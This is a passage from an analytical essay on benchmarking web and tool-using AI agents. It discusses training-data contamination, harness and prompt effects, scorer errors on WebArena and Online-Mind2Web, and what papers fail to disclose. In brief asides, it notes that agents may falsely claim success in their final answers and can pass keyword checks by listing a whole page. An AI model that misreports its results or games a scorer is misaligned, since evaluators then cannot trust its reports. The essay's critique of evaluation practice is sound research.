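Zhang and colleagues tested their 32-billion-parameter model on one benchmark outside the training tasks, the tool-calling test BFCL. After training, its overall score rose from 59.9% to 61.4%, and its multi-turn score rose from 16.2% to 19.2%. The gain on the five training tasks was 33 points. They didn't run GPT-5 or Claude on BFCL, where a comparison would have been most informative about general ability.

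### What the proprietary models may have practised

The second premise, that the proprietary model is new to the environment, is an assumption. ALFWorld and WebShop, including their training sets, were public years before GPT-5 came out. Its developer could have trained it on them deliberately, or unintentionally included tasks and solutions in text collected from the web. Outsiders can't check because developers disclose so little about their training data.

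Even the "untrained" models in these comparisons have had some relevant training. Bai and colleagues note that Qwen3-VL's developers trained it on data from web environments, using a particular prompt. With that prompt, it scores 27.4% on WebGym's test before any further training, slightly more than with the prompt Bai and colleagues wrote. Companies that sell browser agents have probably done at least as much training of this kind.

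Hidden practice by a proprietary model would probably inflate its score. If GPT-5 had trained on WebShop, a small model's lead over it there would be more impressive than it looks. If o3 had seen the test questions in AgentGym-RL's search collections, which have been public for years, its lead in search would be less impressive, because it could have recalled some answers.

The scores are weak evidence of whether a proprietary model has practised in the test environment. GPT-5 gets 33.7% in WebShop, while a model with 3 billion parameters gets 52.1% after AgentRL's training. GPT-5 therefore probably didn't practise for long in the same format, but it could have practised with other actions or another prompt. Dates are more useful, because a model can't have trained on tasks written after its release. Fresh test tasks therefore rule out memorised answers, but not practice on older tasks in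 the same environment.

### Evening out the practice

The easiest remedy is to show the proprietary model how the environment works. AgentRL gave the proprietary models one worked example for the knowledge graph and gave the trained models none. The trained 32-billion-parameter model still beat GPT-5 there by 77.0% to 64.1%, so unfamiliarity with the tool format probably doesn't explain that lead. One example can't teach a model much about a particular website, though. AgentGym-RL could have given o3 several successful trajectories from the WebArena training tasks, chosen for their similarity to the task at hand.

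Another option is to tune both sides. Researchers usually can't update a proprietary model's weights as they can an open model's, but they can improve its prompt by trial and error on the same training tasks. The GEPA results suggest that a few hundred attempts can be enough to make a difference. Researchers then have to decide whether "the same amount of practice" means equal numbers of tasks, equal numbers of attempts or equal spending, since each would give a different contest. For the firm with one internal system, equal spending is the natural choice, provided it includes the cost of running the agent afterwards.

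Researchers can also give the same training to a much larger open-weight model. It would be an imperfect substitute for GPT-5, but they would know how it had practised in the test environment.

For claims about general ability, the most useful addition would be a row for each proprietary model in a table like those of AgentRL and the follow-up to AgentGym-RL. Readers could then compare these models with trained agents in environments the agents had not trained in. It would be better still to train an agent in four environments and test it in a fifth, repeating this until each environment had been left out once. The agent would then have learned how to work with tools and recover from errors, but would not have practised in the environment where it is compared with GPT-5. This would take five training runs instead of one, which is probably why so few papers do it.

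## Were the models run with the same harness, settings and budget?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with a particular harness as well as in a particular environment. *OpenWebRL* reports two browsing scores for GPT-5, with different harnesses and turn limits, that are nearly 15 points apart. The AgentGym-RL agent's lead over GPT-4o is about as large, so readers need to know how much of such a lead could come from the harness.

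### What the harness determines

The harness determines what text the model receives on each turn, which actions it can take, how it must write them, what happens after a mistake and when the attempt ends. In AgentGym-RL's WebArena tests, the model receives a text outline of the page, the page's address, the open tabs and its own previous action. To enter text in a search box, it must write "type" and then, each in square brackets, the box's number, the text, and a 1 or 0 for whether to press Enter.

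Xi and colleagues print a SciWorld attempt that shows how a rejected action can affect the attempt. The task is to measure the melting point of water in the kitchen. The agent has to "focus on" the thermometer and then the water, using a command that signals which object it means to work with. It must finish by focusing on a red box if the melting point is above −10 °C, or a green box if it is below.

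The trained agent enters the kitchen on turn 8, picks up the thermometer on turn 10 and focuses on it on turn 11. On turn 12 it writes "focus on the water", and the environment returns "No known action matches that input". It repeats the command on turn 13 and gets the same message. On turn 14 it writes that water melts at 0 °C and focuses on the red box, which is the right box, but the score is 0.

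The environment didn't recognise the command, and its reply didn't indicate whether the wording was wrong or the water was out of reach. The agent then gave up on the measurement, which is the failure Xi and colleagues criticise. A harness that answered a rejected command with a list of valid ones might have let the attempt succeed. AgentGym-RL's software can supply such a list, and agents in BabyAI can ask for it. This agent solves 57% of the SciWorld tasks after long practice with the commands, so a model using them for the first time will probably have more of them rejected.

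Harnesses also differ in how they read a model's output. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes some harnesses that receive each action as a structured object from the provider's interface and others that extract it from the model's text. After an invalid action, a harness may show the model the error, repair the action or ask again. A tool description written for one provider may also fail with another, because OpenAI's strict mode requires a value for every field of a tool call, while Google's Gemini supports only some of the standard ways to describe a tool.

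### How much a harness can change a score

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks in web navigation, coding, scientific research and customer service. They made 21,730 attempts, at a cost of about $40,000, and used two harnesses on some of the benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, which uses live websites, Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, so a study that used only one of these harnesses would have favoured one company's models.

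One line of a prompt can affect a model's score. The prompt for AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web tasks, includes an instruction not to guess. OpenAI's o3 scored 38.8% on the benchmark and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 7.3%. Kapoor and colleagues examined the records and found that some models, including Opus 4.1, had the right information but withheld an answer because they weren't sure it was sufficient. The instructions also conflicted on what to do when the agent found nothing. The benchmark required an empty answer, while the harness required an answer marked as unsuccessful. Some models explained why they had no answer, and the scorer counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

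Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the harness often matters at least as much as the model when the models have similar ability. Their best-known example is from SWE-bench Pro, a software repair benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a coding product from Claude's developer. Six leading models score within 4.9 points of each other in the standard harness.

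They split the variation in scores into three parts. If B(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H, then

Var(B) = Var_M(E_H[B]) + Var_H(E_M[B]) + Var(interaction).

The terms measure how much models differ on average across harnesses, how much harnesses differ on average across models, and how well particular harnesses suit particular models. Two pairs of models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard show why the third term, the interaction, matters. The scores are percentages.

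| Benchmark | Model | Specialised harness | General harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair, 50 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 34 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 | 46 | 12 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing scientific papers, 45 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1 | 35.6 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 26.7 | 35.6 |

For the software repair tasks, the model, harness and interaction terms are 121, 289 and 0. The harness matters more than the model, but both models lose 34 points in the general harness, so their ranking stays the same. For CORE-Bench, the terms are about 37, 3 and 37. Opus 4.1 leads by 24 points in one harness and ties in the other, which is a much bigger problem for comparing the models. The figures are rough because the tests are small.

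The argument in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* has limits. Many of its examples come from public leaderboards, where large effects attract attention, and some compare a generic harness with one from the model's own developer. The paper also excludes comparisons in which one model is far more capable than the other. Its argument therefore has little bearing on comparisons between o3 and an untrained 7-billion-parameter model, but it is relevant to comparisons between o3 and the trained version, which has almost the same overall score as o3.

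The SWE-bench results come from coding, and CORE-Bench also consists largely of installing and running code. They are relevant to web, search and game agents because those agents run in the same kind of loop, in which the harness selects the context, reads the actions and handles errors. The size of the effect may differ, though, because a coding harness can add editors, test runners and even a second agent that searches the code, while an agent in BabyAI chooses from a handful of commands. The evidence from outside coding is the browser results above and a test on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk. Zhang and colleagues (a different group) found in *Double Measurement Confound* that τ-bench's four built-in harnesses shifted one model's reward by up to 0.267 and changed the ranking of models. None of these tests used WebArena, SciWorld or BabyAI.

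### When the harness does the work

That study mainly audited the group's own benchmark, ComtradeBench. An agent has to fetch every page of a set of trade records from a service that sometimes fails, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the result. The frontier models Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, while a script with fixed rules and no language model scored 96.8.

The script did so well because the harness retried failed requests, turned the pages, removed the unwanted rows and submitted the records, leaving the model only to choose the query and decide when to stop. The scorer checked the format of the submission and the agent's own report but did not compare the records with the correct ones, so an invented set of records received the same 0.987 as the correct set.

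Zhang and colleagues returned the decisions to the models and replaced the scorer with F1, which combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of correct records that the agent submitted. Eight models then scored between 0.974 (Claude Fable 5) and 0.000 (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B). Changing the scorer alone would not have separated them, because the models submitted identical data in the original harness. The zeros may exaggerate the difference in judgement, since each model also had to write out the full set of cleaned records, and the weakest may have failed at that mechanical step.

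ComtradeBench is an extreme case, but a milder version of the same problem would still make it easier for a small model to "match" a frontier model. The more of the task a harness does, the closer together the models score. Running a simple script without a language model is an easy way to check for this.

### One harness for everyone, or the best one for each

Using the same harness for every model can still favor the trained agents. AgentGym-RL's agents had hundreds of weight updates in which to adapt to the harness used in the test, while o3 had none. A harness that requires a written thought and a text command on every turn may also suit o3 poorly, because o3 already reasons before it answers and OpenAI offers a structured interface for its tool calls.

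The alternative is to run each model in the harness that suits it best. This removes the handicap, but a model could then win because of better software around it. In a paper about a training method, the result would then partly reflect the harness.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues propose ranking models and complete systems separately. In a model comparison, researchers hold the harness fixed and change only the model. In a system comparison, each competitor uses its own prompts, memory and tools, under common rules about tasks and resources. The paper compares this to motor racing, where a test bench can show which engine is more powerful, while a lap time also depends on the car, driver, tyres and strategy. A third test, for robustness, checks whether either result holds when conditions change in ways the researchers announced beforehand.

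Zhu and colleagues want every paper to state what it is comparing, which parts are fixed, whether it tested one set of conditions or several, and which other published results are comparable. By these standards, AgentGym-RL compares models in one harness, and it supports the claim that the trained agent scores higher than Gemini-2.5-Pro in that harness. *OpenWebRL*'s table mixes comparisons of models with comparisons of complete systems, because its Qwen scores come from a shared set-up and its GPT-5 and Gemini scores belong to complete systems.

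Separating the questions doesn't remove the advantage of having trained in the shared harness, but the robustness test can measure it. Researchers could run the trained agent and o3 in two or three harnesses that neither has trained in, with different command names, observation layouts or ways of submitting an action. If the trained agent kept its score, it would have learned something about the tasks. If its score fell sharply while o3's stayed about the same, much of its lead would have come from knowing the format. This test requires no further training, so it takes far less compute than retraining an agent for each held-out environment.

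### Odd baseline results in AgentGym-RL

Some of the untrained models in AgentGym-RL do surprisingly badly. These are four examples, with task counts worked out from the printed percentages:

| Where | Model with the odd score | Tasks solved | Comparison model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 25 of 200 (12.5%) | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 42 of 200 (21.0%) |
| SciWorld | DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 3 of 200 (1.5%) |
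| WebArena, shop content | o3 | 0 of 15 | o4-mini | 4 of 15 (26.7%) |
| BabyAI | Qwen3-8B | 35 of 90 (38.9%) | Qwen3-4B | 49 of 90 (54.4%) |

Gemini-2.5-Pro is larger and more expensive than Flash, and it beats Flash in the other four environments. Qwen3-8B beats Qwen3-4B everywhere except BabyAI. The two reversals have *z* values of 2.3 and 2.1, which would be significant if someone had predicted them. But they stand out among many possible pairs, so they could still be due to chance.

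Chance is a less likely explanation for o3's score of zero. If o3 were as good as o4-mini, which solved 4 of those 15 tasks, it would fail all 15 about 1% of the time. Chance can't plausibly explain DeepSeek-V3's low scores. It solved one SciWorld task, while Llama-3.1-70B, an older and much smaller model, solved 50. It also failed all five BabyAI tasks of one type that most of the large models solved every time. Its scores on search and WebArena are unremarkable, so the problem seems specific to the simulated worlds.

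These patterns are what one would expect if a model kept writing commands that the environment rejected, but they could have other causes. A model may ignore the instruction to focus on an object first, or spend its turns exploring. The provider's service may also have failed during the test. Kapoor and colleagues found that an agent that hits a rate limit can fail silently and have a wrong answer recorded. OpenAI also removed a setting from o3 and o4-mini that many harnesses used to stop a model's output at a chosen point, which broke several of those harnesses. AgentGym-RL's search prompt depends on the model stopping after each query to wait for results, but there is no evidence that this change affected the study.

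Researchers can find out by reading the attempts. AgentGym-RL's software includes a viewer that replays them turn by turn, so its researchers could count the rejected commands for each model. Kapoor and colleagues had a language model read 1,634 records from their own tests and look for problems of this kind. On AssistantBench, it found obstacles such as browser crashes in 56% of the failed attempts and 2% of the successful ones.

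Gemini-2.5-Pro would need to score about 63% in SciWorld to match the trained agent's overall score, and no model in the study scored that high there. With o3's SciWorld score of 41.5%, Gemini's average would be 57.6%, against 61.8% for the trained agent. A harness problem in SciWorld alone could therefore explain much of the trained agent's 10-point lead over Gemini, but probably not all of it. If o3 had solved four of the 15 shop-content tasks, its average would have been 64.1% instead of 62.5%, and its lead over the trained agent would have been 2.3 points instead of 0.7.

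### Turn limits, sampling and reasoning effort

In each environment, AgentGym-RL tests every model with the same turn limit. This is fairer than *OpenWebRL*'s unequal limits, although those put the trained agent at a disadvantage and so make its results more impressive.

Equal turn limits can still favour a model trained under them. In SciWorld's table-salt task, the trained agent's published solution takes eight turns because it uses the fact that salt doesn't conduct electricity to choose the right box without a test. A model that first finds a battery and wires, then builds a circuit to test the salt, needs more turns and may run out. Xi and colleagues tried longer limits only with their own agent and open-weight Qwen models, so we don't know how much o3 or Gemini would gain from ten more turns.

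Unequal turn limits in training also affect a comparison between two of the trained agents. In search, the fixed-limit version was trained with 5 turns and tested with 10, while the staged version was trained with up to 10. Some of the staged version's 4.25-point lead may come from training with the longer limit.

The appendix lists a sampling temperature of 1.0 for the training attempts but no temperature for the tests. It also omits the reasoning effort for o3 and o4-mini, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort for four models across several benchmarks and harnesses. More effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 cases, so the high setting can't be assumed to be the strongest. The result doesn't show that more reasoning lowers accuracy, because at least half of the cases would be expected to show equal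 or lower accuracy if effort made no difference.

Setting o4-mini's reasoning effort to high lowered its AssistantBench score from 28.1% to 23.8% and raised its CORE-Bench score from 17.8% to 26.7%. These are single runs on 33 and 45 tasks, so chance may account for some of the change. But o4-mini is only 3.1 points behind the trained agent in AgentGym-RL, and a different setting could plausibly close or widen that gap. The "high" setting also differs between companies. In the software Kapoor and colleagues used, it gave Claude models 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its figure.

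A model's name may not identify its version either. When DeepSeek released a new version of R1, the hosting company Together AI began serving it under the old name the same day, so tests run the day before and the day after would appear to use the same model. Xi and colleagues avoid this problem for the two DeepSeek models by giving dated version names.

### What a score costs

A turn limit doesn't equalise computation, because a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before each action. Higher spending doesn't reliably lead to a higher score either. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, but their scores were two points apart. On AssistantBench, o3 cost $15 for 33 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.1 with high effort cost $780 and scored 25 points lower.

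Low cost is probably the strongest argument for small trained agents, so papers that leave out cost weaken their own case. AgentGym-RL charts its training time but gives no cost for the tests. If its 7-billion-parameter agent costs a small fraction of what o3 does per task, matching o3 or falling slightly short of it would be a useful result. A user who can check the results might also get several attempts from the small agent for the price of one from o3. Token counts are worth reporting alongside dollars because prices change quickly. The price of o3 had fallen by 80% from its launch by the time Kapoor and colleagues wrote.

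High costs also limit which comparisons researchers run. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected the evaluation to cost about $20,000, and they ran most of their tests only once.

### What papers leave out

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began with two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on the same benchmark, and they couldn't tell which score to cite. They then rated twelve well-known benchmark papers 0, 0.5 or 1 on their disclosure of each of five things: the identity of the benchmark, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the breakdown of failures.

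The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four papers on ordinary question or programming tests. None of the eight reported what it cost to run the models. None met the strict standard for fully specifying a harness, which required a fingerprint of the exact software image. WebArena's paper scored 0.50, with full marks for model settings. AgentBench scored highest of the eight, at 0.70, partly because it counts failures by type, such as invalid actions and running out of turns.

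This was a pilot study in which one person scored each paper once. It covers papers that introduced benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well later papers on trained agents describe their tests. Its template for reporting a run is still a good starting point. For a comparison between a trained agent and proprietary models, a paper should give at least:

- the version of the benchmark, the list of test tasks and the version of the scorer;
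- the harness code and full prompts, including the action format, the turn limit and the response to an invalid action, with a note of which models trained in that harness;
- the exact version and provider of each model, the dates of the runs, the temperature, the reasoning effort, the maximum output length and the number of attempts per task;
- the turns, tokens and dollars each model used, and the prices behind the dollar figure;
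- the number of failures of each kind for every model, separating wrong results from rejected actions, exhausted turn limits and provider errors. For DeepSeek-V3 in SciWorld, this would show how many of its 199 failures began with a command the environment didn't recognise.

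## What do web scores measure?

A success rate depends on the tasks and the scorer as well as the harness, so it can mislead even when researchers document the harness completely. For web agents, the tasks and scorers have changed so often that two scores labelled "WebArena" may come from different tests.

### One WebArena task, from instruction to verdict

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of an online shop, a Reddit-style forum, the code-hosting site GitLab and the software shop staff use to manage content. They filled the copies with data from real websites and added a map, a calculator, a notepad and English Wikipedia. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, or about 3.3 tasks per template.

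In one task, the user wants to post a question about whether they need a car in New York. The agent has to find the right forum, write the post and submit it. The scorer then opens the latest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc", which marks the New York forum, and that its text contains "a car in NYC". If both checks succeed, the agent scores 1.

The checks accept any sequence of actions that produces a suitable post, which is an advantage over comparing the agent's clicks with a reference solution. But they only approximate the instruction. They would reject "Should I rent a car if I visit New York City?" because it lacks the required words, and accept "Nobody needs a car in NYC" although it isn't a question.

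When a task asks for information, the scorer may require an exact match or look for certain words in the answer. For answers that can take many forms, a language model (originally GPT-4) decides whether the answer means the same as the reference. *WebChoreArena* (2025) notes that some tasks require an exact match without telling the agent to give only the answer, so a few extra words cause a failure. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) warns that an agent can pass a check for certain words by listing everything on the page. It also describes a task that asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes, but the judging model wrongly accepted an agent's answer of 53 minutes (45 for the walk and 8 for the drive).

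An attempt can also be wrongly scored as a success because an earlier attempt's changes are still on the site. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) reports six such cases in its own tests of web agents, though none among the 37 WebArena attempts it audited.

Some WebArena tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list, and the right answer is "N/A". Zhou and colleagues' percentages imply that there are 36 of these tasks, so a program that always answered "N/A" would score 4.4%. One of Google's models scored 5.05%, and the best GPT-4 agent scored 14.41%. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of the tasks. Half of their failures came from misreading the instruction, giving an incomplete answer or leaving the task unfinished.

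### How often the scorer is wrong

For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts judged recorded attempts at web tasks. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, set the experts' success rates beside those from WebArena's own scorer:

| Model | Experts | WebArena's scorer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 55.1% | 30.8% | −24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | −16.7 |
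| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | −4.0 |

The percentages are consistent with 78 attempts per model, or 76 for Llama 3.3. The scorer missed many successes, and the experts rejected about 21% of the successes it recorded. It underrated the two proprietary models far more than the two open-weight ones. It also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts rated GPT-4o 9 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL.

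Errors like these could favour an agent that trained with the same scorer, as Wei and colleagues' agent did. The table includes no agent trained on WebArena by reinforcement learning, so it can't show how large any such advantage is.

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5, a frontier model, in four set-ups on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 tasks. They then reviewed every attempt that the scorer had failed. In one failed attempt, the model had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. By its fourth step it had worked out that the drive takes about 3 hours 24 minutes, but it wrote its final action in an invalid format and the run ended in an error.

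In each set-up, the reviewers found 9 to 14 successes that the scorer had missed. Counting these raised the success rates from 26–31% to 35–38%. Gan and colleagues reviewed only the failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores.

The corrections are as large as some of the leads reported for trained agents. On WebArena-Lite, Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model solved 74 tasks and o3 solved 65, a difference of about one standard error. If o3's score had left out as many successes as GPT-5.5's did, correcting it would erase the lead unless the trained agent's score also rose.

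*WebArena Verified*, a workshop paper from December 2025, repairs the benchmark by checking all 812 tasks, clarifying ambiguous instructions and replacing the scoring rules. The agent must now return a structured record of whether it looked something up, changed something or only navigated, and whether it succeeded. The public release, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), scores this record together with a log of the browser's network traffic, without a judging model.

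One of the repaired tasks is to report the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. In ServiceNow's worked example, the agent's answer mixes abbreviated month names ("Jan", "Feb") with full ones ("March", "April"). The agent passes because the scorer converts the names to a single form before comparing them. The new record also prevents some false successes. The original scorer checked only the page, so it could pass an agent that opened the right page but never returned the data. For one baseline agent, the repairs cut the number of missed successes by about 11%.

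### Why two WebArena scores may not match

The test sets differ in size and content. Papers report scores on the full benchmark, on WebArena-Lite, or on private samples such as AgentGym-RL's 50 tasks. The repaired benchmark's "Hard" subset had 137 tasks in the workshop paper and has 258 in the public release. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on 789 of the 812 repaired tasks because its researchers couldn't download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 require. *AutoGLM* (2024) puts scores from the full set and the Lite set in one chart, but discloses this in a note.

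The scorers also differ. According to *Web-Shepherd* (2025), WebArena-Lite has corrected scoring code. *Surfer 2* (2025) uses its own corrections to 71 tasks and language models as judges. Some papers report web results from a different environment. *Turn-PPO* (2025), for example, uses WebShop for both training and testing, which Zhou and colleagues classify as lacking both realistic websites and diverse tasks.

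WebRL, an early reinforcement learning method for WebArena, shows how a score can change even with the same weights. According to *AutoGLM*, WebRL first trains the model to imitate about 1,000 demonstrations, then trains it on easier and harder variations of the tasks it failed. Wei and colleagues report a score of 42.4% for WebRL's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports 38.8% for the public weights. Wei and colleagues apparently copied their figure from the original paper. WebRL's score on map tasks is consistent with a set of 30 tasks, while their own agent's score is consistent with 26.

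The table sets these results beside those of recent frontier models, including two from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*.

| System | Reported | Test set | What the model receives | Scorer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL, Llama 8B | 2024 | Lite | page code as text | built-in rules | 42.4% |
| WebRL, public weights run again | March 2026 | Lite | page code as text | built-in rules | 38.8% |
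| WebAgent-R1, Llama 8B | May 2025 | Lite | page code as text | built-in rules | 44.8% |
| o3, run for the WebAgent-R1 study | May 2025 | Lite | page code as text | built-in rules | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.5, best set-up | October 2026 | Lite | page text, memory notes and written guides | built-in rules | 30.9% |
| The same GPT-5.5 attempts | October 2026 | Lite | page text, memory notes and written guides | rules, then human review | 38.2% |
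| GPT-5.2 | March 2026 | WebArena-Verified | page code and screenshots | repaired rules | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | WebArena-Verified | page code and screenshots | repaired rules | 67.3% |

In the WebArena-Lite rows, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025 scores higher than GPT-5.5, but this doesn't show that it browses better. GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, scores more than twice as high as GPT-5.5 on the repaired benchmark, and the harness probably explains much of this difference. GPT-5.5 had at most 25 actions per task. Of the 102 attempts that still counted as failures after human review, 32 failed mainly because the model kept scrolling up and down, and another nine failed because of invalid action formats.

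Written guides to the websites changed which tasks GPT-5.5 could solve. Given 25 actions, it solved 20 tasks only with the guides and 14 only without them, a net gain of six that could be due to chance. One of the 20 was to subscribe to a trending forum thread, the same kind of task as the "pittsburgh" one that AgentGym-RL's agent solved. The guides gave GPT-5.5 some of the knowledge that a trained agent gets from practice on the sites.

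A high score in a paper on reinforcement learning may come from a system that includes a proprietary model. *OpAgent* (2026) describes training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on WebArena. According to Steel, a software vendor that tracks agent benchmarks, the paper's 71.6% score comes from a different system, in which Gemini 3 Pro plans and a separately trained Qwen model locates items on the page.

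### Live websites and automatic judges

WebVoyager became a popular test of agents on live websites, and by early 2025 the developers of two agents, OpenAI's Operator and Browser Use, had reported success rates close to 90%. Xue and colleagues suspected the test was too easy, so they built a simple agent that typed a query into Google, clicked a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks without doing anything else on the websites.

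Online-Mind2Web is a harder test than WebVoyager, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites compared with WebVoyager's 15. Its tasks are graded by how many steps a person needed, with 83 easy (up to 5 steps), 143 medium (6 to 10) and 74 hard (11 or more). A simple search agent solved 22% of a sample of these tasks, including about half of the easy ones but only 3% of the hard ones.

Xue and colleagues tested six agents, giving each the address of the website and telling it not to use Google. At least two people judged every attempt, and a third settled disagreements. Operator scored 61.3% and Browser Use 30.0%, far below their WebVoyager results. The tasks were harder and the agents were not allowed to use Google, but part of the drop probably came from the scoring. WebVoyager's judge, a language model, reads the agent's final answer, in which the agent may claim success when it has failed. Using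 GPT-4o, this judge matched the human verdicts on 73.9% of attempts.

Human judges are too slow and expensive for routine testing, so Xue and colleagues also built an automatic one, called WebJudge. It first has a language model list the requirements of the task. The model then rates each screenshot for relevance, and finally it reaches a verdict from the requirements, the most relevant screenshots and the agent's actions. It ignores the agent's final answer. WebJudge agreed with people on 83.6% of attempts when it used GPT-4o and 85.7% when it used o4-mini. The success rates below, in per cent, come from the same attempts:

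| Agent | People | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3 | 71.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 | 59.7 | 47.3 |
| SeeAct | 30.7 | 39.8 | 30.0 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 | 40.1 | 26.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 | 35.8 | 24.0 |
| Agent-E | 28.0 | 34.7 | 27.0 |

Both versions of the judge, GPT-4o and o4-mini, separate the two best agents from the rest. They are less reliable for close comparisons because their errors differ between agents. Operator leads Claude Computer Use 3.7 by 5 points in human scoring, which could be chance, but by 12 and 11 points in the two judges' scoring. Switching from GPT-4o to o4-mini also lowers every agent's score by 8 to 14 points. Scores from two papers that use different judges can therefore differ by that much even if their agents perform equally well.

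Published scores for GPT-5 on Online-Mind2Web differ widely. GPT-5 scored 42.3% in tests by Kapoor and colleagues, the best result they obtained. A table published by Yang and colleagues gives an average for GPT-5 with labelled screenshots that implies a score of about 58%, in a different harness. Scores vary even more between benchmarks. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports baseline success rates of 38–43% on WebArena-Lite, 15–22% on Online-Mind2Web and 86–90% on a third set of web tasks.

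### Frozen copies and live sites

Frozen copies of websites, such as those in WebArena, give every agent the same pages. Researchers can reset them after each attempt, let agents place orders or delete posts without harm, and check the result in the site's database. These features also make the copies useful for training. Wei and colleagues train on the 647 WebArena tasks outside the Lite set. Since each WebArena template has 3.3 tasks on average, many of the 165 Lite test tasks probably share a template with a training task.

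Solutions to WebArena tasks are public as well. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) used successful attempts from the best agents on WebArena's leaderboard as training data. Anyone who trains on such attempts has to remove the test tasks first.

Frozen sites also produce fewer errors and interruptions than live ones. *WAREX* simulates network errors, server faults and unexpected pop-ups on WebArena and two other benchmarks, and reports large drops in success rates. The copies still need maintenance, as the missing Wikipedia download shows. Agents that share one copy during training can also interfere with each other, a problem that *WEBSERV* (2025) raises about the set-up Wei and colleagues used.

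Live websites include these everyday problems, but the sites change. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web, published in 2023, 47% were no longer possible or had outdated solutions. They promise to replace expired tasks in Online-Mind2Web with others of similar difficulty, which keeps the test usable but means that scores from different years may be based on different tasks. They also left out websites with strong bot protection, so a high score is little evidence of how well an agent handles those sites.

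Testing on live websites doesn't prevent agents from training on those sites either. Yang and colleagues trained their agent on live websites, and any developer can do the same. Preventing this overlap requires excluding the test websites from the training tasks, as WebGym does. A frozen benchmark could also keep whole websites out of training, but WebArena has too few sites for this to be a broad test.

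### Where frontier models stand in late 2026

The best reported scores on live websites are now close to the maximum. OpenAI reports 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web for GPT-5.4, which works from screenshots alone. Steel's Online-Mind2Web leaderboard lists 97.0% for a Browser Use product, and the best WebVoyager score that Steel tracks is 98.5%. Browser Use scored its own product with its own judge, so its lead over GPT-5.4 may not be real. WebJudge's verdicts differed from human judgments on about 43 of every 300 attempts, while the gap between 93% and 97% is 12 tasks in 300. Newer judges may be more accurate, but they would have to be much more accurate to rank agents this close together.

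These scores leave little room to measure further progress. OpenAI's announcement of a newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses Mind2Web to show the model's speed. With an updated harness, GPT-6 Astra completes tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol.

WebArena scores are lower, but the benchmark is not much better at separating frontier models. GPT-5.4 beats GPT-5.2 by 1.9 points on WebArena-Verified, which is less than one standard error even if OpenAI ran all 812 tasks. The two models clearly differ in how well they use a computer, since GPT-5.4 scores 75.0% and GPT-5.2 scores 47.3% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer.

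The benchmarks still separate weaker agents. On WebArena-Lite, the scoring errors found so far are too small to explain the gain from Wei and colleagues' training. On Online-Mind2Web, Yang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent scores about 67%, a figure implied by the average they report. That is above Operator's 61.3% from early 2025 but about 26 points below GPT-5.4, though the three scores come from different judges.

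To compare an agent with frontier models in late 2026, researchers could run both on the hard subset of WebArena-Verified, with the same harness and scorer. OSWorld 2.0, which covers a wider range of computer work, also leaves room for improvement. GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% there and takes about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% and takes about 75 minutes.

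## What do search scores measure?

A search agent can only read what its search engine returns, so its score depends on the engine as well as the questions and the scorer. The score also depends on what the model already knew, because an agent can answer correctly without finding anything.

### Two kinds of test called deep search

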